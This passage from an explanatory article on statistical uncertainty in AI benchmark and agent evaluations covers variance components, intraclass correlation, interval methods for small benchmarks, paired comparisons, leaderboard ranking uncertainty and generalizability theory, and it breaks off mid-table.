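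The rough estimate also affects the other column. If the true standard deviation between runs were a quarter lower or higher than 1.5, the standard error for new tasks with ten runs would be 1.8 or 1.2 points, respectively, instead of 1.6. An evaluator who has the result of every attempt can avoid this problem by averaging the $m$ results for each task and applying the formula for independent tasks to the $n$ averages. Anthropic notes that Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, does this when the user sets the number of repetitions, which Inspect calls epochs.

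The results of every attempt also give a better estimate of the within-task variance. If an agent succeeds in $s$ of $m$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is $s(m-s)/\big(m(m-1)\big)$, and the evaluator averages it over all tasks. With two runs, the average is half the share of tasks on which the outcomes differed. DeepSWE-preview's within-task variance of 0.1125 therefore means that the outcomes of two of its runs would differ on about 22% of the tasks.

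A common mistake is to pool all the attempts as if each were a separate task. In this example, pooling would give 5,000 results and a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2257/5000}$, or 0.7 points. That is less than half the correct figure for new tasks, but higher than the correct figure for the same tasks. Miller warns against pooling because repeated answers to one question are not independent and form a cluster, just as questions about one passage do.

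Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of a true/false test where a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. If temperature 0 makes the model always give its more probable answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-task variance falls to 0, but the between-task variance rises to 1/4. The standard error of one run is therefore unchanged, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

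### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the between-task share of the variance:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}.$$

The ICC is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard and the results differ only by chance. In the example, DeepSWE-preview's ICC is 0.50.

Two tests with the same average score can have very different ICCs. In NIST's analysis, a set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results on "Penguins in a Table" varied more between questions, but less between attempts at the same question, than results on "Formal Fallacies", so repeated runs would reduce the standard error more for "Formal Fallacies".

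*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the ICC of agents on all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. The last column, calculated from the published variances, is the share of questions on which two runs of the same agent would disagree.

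| Test | Model | Score (%) | Between-task variance | ICC | Two runs disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 0.100 | 0.56 | 16 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3 | 0.185 | 0.77 | 11 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2 | 0.119 | 0.66 | 12 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2 | 0.187 | 0.75 | 13 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 0.019 | 0.30 | 9 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2 | 0.160 | 0.63 | 19 |
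| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5 | 0.174 | 0.74 | 13 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3 | 0.088 | 0.50 | 18 |

An agent's consistency is better measured by its within-task variance than by the ICC, which also depends on the variance between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues treat the ICC as a measure of consistency, and conclude that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. On Level 3, the hardest part of GAIA, GPT-5's ICC is twice as high as GPT-4o's, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency. But two runs of GPT-5 disagree on about twice as many questions as two runs of GPT-4o. GPT-4o has a low ICC because it fails nearly every question, which leaves little variance between questions.

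The ICC is still useful for planning, because it determines how much repeated runs can help. Unlimited runs would reduce the variance of a score for new tasks by a fraction of 1 − ICC. That fraction is half for DeepSWE-preview and only about a quarter for GPT-5 on the first two levels of GAIA. The ICC is different from the reliability coefficient described earlier for judges, which concerns differences between systems. An agent can therefore have an ICC near 1 on a benchmark where its score is indistinguishable from its competitors' scores.

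Estimates of the ICC from a few runs tend to be too high. GPT-4o's estimated ICC on Level 3 was 0.43 with two runs per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks because the estimate takes that many to stabilize. However, most of the decline seems to come from their formula, which uses the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance. Chance variation in those averages adds $\sigma_W^2/m$ to the result. For GPT-5 on Level 1 with two runs, this error alone would raise an ICC of 0.77 to the 0.80 they report. Subtracting $\sigma_W^2/m$ removes the bias, so an evaluator who does this may need far fewer runs.

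The paper also contains an example of the pooling mistake, a standard error formula that divides by the total number of attempts. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, this formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points. The confidence interval in the paper's table, 68.9% to 85.8%, implies a standard error of 4.2 points, so the researchers evidently calculated the interval correctly from the task averages.

### Small benchmarks

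Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation can be poor when a benchmark has few tasks. If an agent solves 20 out of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 100% to 100%, although the agent could still fail the next task.

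Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals contain the true success rate (their coverage). They simulated pass/fail benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also had poor coverage.

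Coverage of 92.5% means the interval misses the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which may not matter much in practice. But 92.5% is an average, and the normal approximation is least accurate for very high and very low scores. An agent with a true success rate of 98% will solve all the tasks in a set of 100 about 13% of the time, and its interval will then be 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate.

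Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for independent pass/fail tasks. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed score. The interval's width is never zero, even if the agent solved every task, because a true rate of, say, 90% still has a standard error above zero.

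The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the evaluator believes before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which makes every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After an agent solves $s$ of $n$ tasks, the updated distribution for its success rate $\theta$ is

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+n-s).$$

The beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and most statistical software can calculate it. The middle 95% of the distribution is a credible interval, which means that, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it.

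The next table applies the three methods to a benchmark with 20 tasks.

| Tasks solved | Normal approximation (%) | Wilson (%) | Bayesian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28.1 to 71.9 | 29.9 to 70.1 | 29.8 to 70.2 |
| 18 of 20 | 76.9 to 103.1 | 69.9 to 97.2 | 69.6 to 97.0 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 83.9 to 100 | 83.9 to 99.9 |

The methods give nearly the same interval for an agent that solves half the tasks. For an agent that solves 18, the normal approximation's interval includes impossible scores above 100% and leaves out plausible scores between 70% and 77%.

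Miller recommends the central limit theorem, mainly with benchmarks of hundreds or thousands of questions in mind. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions, but argue for using the alternatives at any size, because these are just as easy to calculate and nobody can say exactly how many questions are enough for the theorem to work well.

Clustered tasks are harder to handle. In another simulation, both the ordinary and the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. That comparison favours the Bayesian model, because the researchers generated the data from the same model. When they changed the distribution of true success rates but kept the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

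The Wilson interval and the simple Bayesian formula also assume one attempt per task. Entering a total of 100 attempts at 20 tasks as $n=100$ would repeat the pooling mistake. A small benchmark with repeated runs needs a model that gives each task its own success rate. The clustered Bayesian model does this if each task is treated as a cluster of attempts.

### Overdispersion

If an agent attempts a task $m$ times and each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Results that vary more than this distribution predicts are overdispersed.

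Buran and Čadek found strong signs of overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. They began with a Rasch model, which predicts an agent's chance of success from its ability and the difficulty of the task. They then replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which matched the results much better. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, whose team includes Buran and Čadek, give the equations for a model of this kind:

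$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha+\theta_i-\delta_j,\qquad y_{ij}\sim\text{BetaBinomial}\big(m,\;\kappa p_{ij},\;\kappa(1-p_{ij})\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of agent $i$, $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the overall level. The number of successes in $m$ attempts is $y_{ij}$. In a beta-binomial model, the agent's actual chance of success on the task is a random draw from a beta distribution with mean $p_{ij}$, and all $m$ attempts share that draw. The parameter $\kappa$ controls how widely the draws spread. When $\kappa$ is very large, they are all close to $p_{ij}$ and the model is nearly binomial.

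Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of success and the agent makes $m=4$ attempts. Under the binomial distribution, all four attempts have the same outcome 12.5% of the time. With $\kappa=2$, every number of successes from 0 to 4 is equally likely, so all four have the same outcome 40% of the time. The correlation between attempts is $1/(\kappa+1)$, or 1/3 here. The variance of the number of successes is $1+(m-1)/(\kappa+1)$ times the binomial variance, or twice as large here, so the four attempts are only as informative about the agent's ability as two independent ones. A smaller $\kappa$ means that repeated attempts agree more often, although the text of *HoF-Bench* states the opposite.

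Simecek and colleagues fitted beta-binomial and binomial versions of the model to results from a security test. In the test, ten AI models searched source code for 95 known vulnerabilities, four times with extra background information and four times without. The beta-binomial version was better at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to. It scored 155 points higher on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 21, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

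The cause of the overdispersion is less clear. Repeated attempts may influence each other or share the same conditions. But independent attempts would produce the same pattern if some agents were unusually good or bad at particular tasks, because a Rasch model has only one ability per agent and one difficulty per task. The second explanation is plausible for the security test, where different AI models missed different vulnerabilities.

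Buran and Čadek report that allowing for overdispersion hardly changes the ranking of agents (the correlation is at least 0.995), but that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty. This warning matters most for methods that treat attempts as independent given the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The standard error based on task averages already allows for correlation between attempts at the same task, because it uses only the differences between the averages.

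Using task averages doesn't account for a disturbance that affects many tasks in the same run, such as a slow server. If disturbances shift the score of a whole run by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$, the square of the standard error increases by $\tau^2/m$, however many tasks there are. With a single run, shifts with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise a standard error of 1.5 points to 1.8. An evaluator can include such shifts in the standard error for the same tasks by calculating it from the scores of whole runs, as in the DeepSWE-preview example. This doesn't work if all the runs take place during the same disturbance.

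### Conditions that stayed the same

If the evaluator tested only one scaffold, user or grader, none of these intervals accounts for switching to another, and a more elaborate statistical model doesn't fix this. For example, Devstral-2's ten runs in nano-agent give a 95% interval for new tasks of about 60% to 67%, but it scored only 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

If a judge model grades every run afresh, the error bar includes the noise in its marks but not its severity.

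An evaluator who wants the interval to include variation from another condition has to vary that condition in the test. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for prompt wording. It treats wordings with the same meaning as a random sample and estimates how many an evaluator needs for a reliable result. The same approach could work for scaffolds, simulated users and judges, but estimating any variance requires at least two of each, and an estimate from two is very rough.

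## When is one model's lead over another real?

A lead is convincing when it is large compared with the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If both models attempted the same tasks, that standard error is usually smaller than their separate error bars suggest. But the gaps between the top models on a crowded leaderboard are often too small to confirm with any statistical test.

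### Comparing scores task by task

Suppose agent A solves 325 of 500 tasks (65%) and agent B solves 300 (60%). The 95% intervals are 60.8% to 69.2% for A and 55.7% to 64.3% for B. The overlap of more than three points does not show whether A's lead is real. For B to be as good as A, A's score would have to be too high and B's too low by enough to account for the gap, and independent errors seldom combine in that way.

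If the agents had attempted different tasks, the variances of their scores would add up. The standard error of the lead would be $\sqrt{2.13^2+2.19^2}$, or 3.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from −1 to 11 points. The agents attempted the same tasks, however, so the evaluator can subtract one result from the other on each task. The score of A on task $i$ has four parts:

$$s_{A,i}=\mu_A+t_i+u_{A,i}+e_{A,i}.$$

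Here $\mu_A$ is A's average ability, $t_i$ is how easy the task is for both agents, $u_{A,i}$ is how well it suits A in particular, and $e_{A,i}$ is chance. The score of B has the same form with the same $t_i$. The difference on task $i$ is therefore

$$d_i=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(u_{A,i}-u_{B,i})+(e_{A,i}-e_{B,i}),$$

and the shared difficulty $t_i$ has cancelled. The paired standard error, which Miller recommends for all such comparisons, is the ordinary standard error of these differences:

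$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}\,.$$

The correlation $r$ measures how strongly the two agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. In the example, suppose both agents solve 253 tasks, neither solves 128, A alone solves 72 and B alone solves 47. Then $r$ is 0.50 and the standard error of the lead falls to 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the lead is 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the lead is statistically significant even though the two agents' error bars overlap.

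For pass/fail tasks, McNemar's test gives nearly the same answer using only the 119 tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed any of those tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 72 to 47 would happen about 3% of the time.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. When two models have similar scores, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-r$, so this factor corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Miller's example, which also uses a correlation of 0.5, gives a reduction of a third instead of a half because of an arithmetic slip. The same slip raises the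 paper's estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from about 730 to 969.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Repeated runs usually help much more in a comparison than they do for a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this by separating two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the benchmark containing these questions instead of others from the same population. For a single score, they correspond to the within-task and between-task variance. For a difference between two models with expected scores $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ on question $i$, the variance per question is

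$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_i\,(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i})}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\sigma_{W,A}^2+\sigma_{W,B}^2}_{\text{prediction noise}}.$$

Two models that do poorly on the same questions have similar expected scores on each question, so pairing makes the first term small. Pairing doesn't reduce the second term, because the randomness in one model's answers is unrelated to the randomness in the other's.

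Wang measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half the standard error from prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large when two training runs were compared on SWE-bench Verified, but both runs started from the same model, so they were probably more alike than two competing products would be. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

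When prediction noise dominates, averaging several runs and pairing the results together make a comparison far more sensitive than either step alone. The table gives Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when a typical model solves half of them. Each entry is the smallest difference between two models that would be significant at the 5% level.

| | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
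|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The effect is similar for an agent like DeepSWE-preview, which had a within-task variance of 0.1125 and a between-task variance of 0.113 on SWE-bench. Suppose another agent has the same variances, and the two agents' expected scores have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. For new tasks, the standard error of the lead is 2.2 points with one run of each agent, 0.9 with ten runs each and 0.7 with unlimited runs. The standard error of DeepSWE-preview's own score falls less, from 2.1 points with one run to 1.5 with unlimited runs.

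Wang also points out that enough runs can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough runs will confirm the difference, but a buyer may not care about it. Evaluators therefore have to decide how large a difference must be to matter.

### How many runs are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. Suppose each of two agents runs $m$ times and the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true difference $\Delta$, so to pass that threshold 80% of the time, $\Delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard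 errors above it. This requires $\Delta\ge(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, or

$$m\;\ge\;2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to their SWE-bench experiment, where the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The formula gives 8.8 runs per agent for a 2-point improvement and 35.3 for a 1-point improvement, which round up to nine and 36. The next table includes the lowest and highest standard deviations they observed.

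| Standard deviation between runs | Runs to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

The smallest entries are too low because the formula is for a known $\sigma$. With two runs of each agent, the estimate of $\sigma$ is so rough that the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30.

The calculation also has a hidden condition. The 1.5 points is the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so the formula treats the task set as fixed. Nine runs of each agent can show that one is 2 points better on SWE-bench Verified, but may not be enough to show that it is better at similar tasks. For that claim, Miller gives the number of tasks $n$ as

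$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_{W,A}^2/m+\sigma_{W,B}^2/m\right)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference in expected scores, which is Wang's data noise. For DeepSWE-preview and the similar agent, $\omega^2$ is 0.0226. With 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point lead then takes about 80 runs of each agent instead of nine. A 1-point lead is out of reach with any number of runs, since it would take almost 1,800 tasks even if chance between runs were zero. These figures depend heavily on how alike the agents are. If the correlation between their expected scores were 0.95 instead of 0.9, 16 runs would be enough for the 2-point lead.

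Standard calculators make it easy to underestimate the number of tasks needed. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 and one run each, and the correct number of tasks is 1,028. Three common tools and formulas give 736 tasks for each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies this by $1-r$ to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number, because 736 is the size of one group and the difference in scores contains the noise of both.

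A result that only just reaches significance can also lose it under another version of the significance test or on a new set of questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points. If the models were equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 4.9% according to one version of McNemar's test and 5.4% according to another. If the true difference were exactly 0.46 points, an evaluation on the same number of new questions would find it significant only about half the time.

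### From pairs to rankings

People who read a leaderboard make many comparisons at once. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about five false differences. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any such error to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by that number minus one, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

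In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model. They compare the model with every other model on the same questions, then count how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. On a leaderboard of 15 models, if three are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its range is 4 to 10.

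The method was applied to 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with scores on each question averaged over 100 versions of the prompt. In high school macroeconomics, the models formed several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals overlapped almost completely, so the data didn't support any ranking. The models may still differ in algebra, because a subject with about 100 questions can reveal only large differences.

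In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini also used 47 of the subjects to predict each model's range of ranks on a new subject. Most models' ranks varied considerably between subjects, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct's were more consistent. More questions would make each subject's ranking more precise but wouldn't remove this variation, which is an interaction between model and subject. They conclude that the variation is large enough to matter when choosing the best model. Someone who needs a model for economics should look at the economics ranking as well as the average.

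Rank intervals can also show a clear winner. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, Neuhof and Benjamini found that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with an interval of 1 to 1. OpenAI's o3 was listed second, but its interval was 2 to 7.

### Can anyone order the top SWE-bench entries?

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (September 2026) compared 134 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard task by task. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten submissions had 285 solved tasks in common, and none of them solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks could help to separate them.

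McNemar's test found no significant difference between any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty, partly because the median gap between neighbours was a single task. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, however, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple tests and 41 after it. The study therefore divides the top thirty into three tiers, or two with Holm's correction. The data can separate some entries near the top of this group from some near the bottom, but they don't support a ranking from 1 to 30.

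The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 submissions with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%. On Verified, removing the tasks that don't distinguish the leaders widened the spread of the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no significant differences between neighbours, because a paired test already ignores tasks with equal results.

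Five combinations of model and scaffold had more than one submission, and the median spread between submissions of the same combination was 5.4 points. One combination solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in its three submissions. A spread of 5.4 points is too large to be chance alone, because two runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would differ by about 1.7 points on average. The repeat submissions came on different dates, so changes to the scaffold probably account for much of the spread.

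Scores for the same model in different scaffolds varied more than repeat submissions did. The median range was 15.6 points, and the 29.8-point maximum mentioned earlier was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds. Ranges tend to grow with the number of entries, and most repeat submissions came in small groups, so these figures exaggerate the contrast. Still, the median scaffold range is wider than the 8.8-point range of the top thirty, so a small lead on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

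### The advantage of picking the best score

The highest score on a leaderboard is usually too high, because the winner was probably helped by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size by drawing random samples of tasks from a leaderboard's results and ranking the models again in each sample. They then measured how much higher each sample's winner scored on that sample than on all the tasks, and scaled the average difference to the full benchmark.

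On a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. Each had an 80% rank interval of 1 to 6, and the top tier contained 13 entries. To check the method on 14 benchmarks, the researchers ranked models on half the tasks and measured their scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

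The top SWE-bench Verified score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven gains are too small to accept without a paired comparison, though they may still be real, since luck had probably inflated the previous record too.

A developer who tests several versions of a model and reports only the best adds to the problem, as does an evaluator who reports only the best of several scaffolds. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be 3.1 points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, the best score will still be about 1.4 points too high.

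*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the final one. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points, and in an experiment on the real site, even submitting identical models gave an advantage. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. They calculate that 27 related variants would need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders know neither the number of variants nor their similarity, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand.

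On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were not statistically significant, even without a correction for hidden attempts. *The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes publishing a set of models that could plausibly be the best instead of a single winner. In its simulations based on a later version of the same leaderboard, the top-scoring model was truly the best 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

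### When the order depends on the statistic

Which of two agents leads can depend on whether the evaluator reports pass@1 or pass^k. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of solving each of ten tasks, while agent B always solves seven of them and never solves the other three.

| | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 64% | 33% | almost 100% |
| Agent B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

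A leads by 10 points on a single attempt, but B leads when two or more attempts in a row must succeed. These are exact probabilities, so more runs would not change either ranking. Even a company that needs every attempt to succeed should prefer B only if its tasks are like the seven B can solve.

The average and pass@k can also rank models differently. In an example from Wang, one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every question. The first has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But with enough attempts and a reliable way to check answers, the second solves every question, while the first still solves only half.

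An evaluator who chooses the statistic after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that favours the preferred agent, which amounts to picking the best of several attempts. Once the statistic is fixed, the paired method works for any of these. For example, with ten runs of each task, the evaluator can estimate pass^5 for both agents on every task, take the difference, and calculate the standard error from those differences.

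## Where should extra evaluation effort go?

Evaluators should put extra effort into whichever condition adds most to the error in their claim, allowing for cost. For a claim about how a model performs across scaffolds, adding a second scaffold can help more than adding any number of tasks. For a claim about one finished agent, new tasks usually help most, but repeated runs are better when new tasks are expensive or unavailable.

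### Planning from a pilot study

Educational testers have long had the same problem. A pupil's essay mark depends partly on the question and the examiner, so an exam board has to choose whether to pay for more questions or more examiners. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to guide such choices and set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later textbook on the method.

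The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, such as the model, and the facets over which the result should hold, such as tasks and scaffolds. Next comes a pilot study that varies every facet, from which the evaluator estimates the variance components. A formula then turns these estimates into the projected reliability of other designs, including ones that nobody has run. For ranking models, the reliability coefficient is

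$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S}+\dfrac{\sigma_E^2}{n_T\,n_S}}.$$

Here every model attempts the same $n_T$ tasks in the same $n_S$ scaffolds. The model variance $\sigma_M^2$ measures how much the models' average scores across all tasks and scaffolds differ. The components $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measure how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task and from scaffold to scaffold. The residual $\sigma_E^2$ contains everything else, including random variation in a single run. The general difficulty of a task and the general quality of a scaffold don't appear, because they raise or lower every model's score equally.

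Suppose the first three components are all 1 and the residual is 3.29. These are variances on the log-odds scale, where 3.29 (or $\pi^2/3$) is the standard value for the chance in one pass/fail result. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3.29}{100}}=0.64.$$

An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the model-by-scaffold term stays at 1/2. Keeping the 50 tasks and using four scaffolds would raise it to 0.78. That doubles the number of runs, but most of the gain is possible without adding runs.

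| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |

The table ignores the work of connecting each scaffold to the benchmark, which in practice makes ten scaffolds much more expensive than two.

If the object of measurement is the whole agent, differences between scaffolds are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The formula becomes

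$$\frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{MS}^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{MS}^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2+\sigma_{ST}^2+\sigma_E^2}{n_T}},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between scaffolds and $\sigma_{ST}^2$ measures how much their relative performance changes between tasks. If these two components are also 1, then 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.97. The same scores can therefore rank agents almost perfectly and models rather poorly.

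### Rankings of agents and rankings of models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found this contrast in real data. They analysed about 30,000 trajectories from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and 13 from Harbor-Index. The HAL data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The table gives their reliability estimates for the nine HAL benchmarks.

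| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
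| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability is at least 0.935 for agents on every benchmark, but ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks and would gain almost nothing from more.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree about models' relative performance on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). On a benchmark like Online Mind2Web, changing the scaffold could produce a very different ranking of models.

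With unlimited tasks, inter-scaffold reliability reduces to $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MS}^2)$, which is also the ranking formula for a single scaffold. The published estimates of the two quantities are nearly equal, so the figures for models seem to describe rankings from one scaffold, although each benchmark has two or three. If so, averaging over two scaffolds would raise the limit from 0.55 to about 0.71 for SWE-bench Verified Mini and from 0.15 to about 0.27 for Online Mind2Web. Both gains are far larger than the gain from unlimited tasks.

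### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model can also do unusually well on one benchmark. Anyone who wants to rank models on agent work in general has to treat the benchmark as another facet. With $n_B$ benchmarks and $n_T$ tasks in each, the denominator of the reliability coefficient becomes

$$\sigma_M^2+\frac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S}+\frac{\sigma_{MBS}^2}{n_B n_S}+\frac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_B n_T}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_B n_T n_S}.$$

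Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their published estimates of the six components are about 0.61, 0.27, 0.13, 0.30, 0.77 and 3.29, in the order of the formula. The next table compares four designs using these estimates.

| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
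|---|---|---|---|---|
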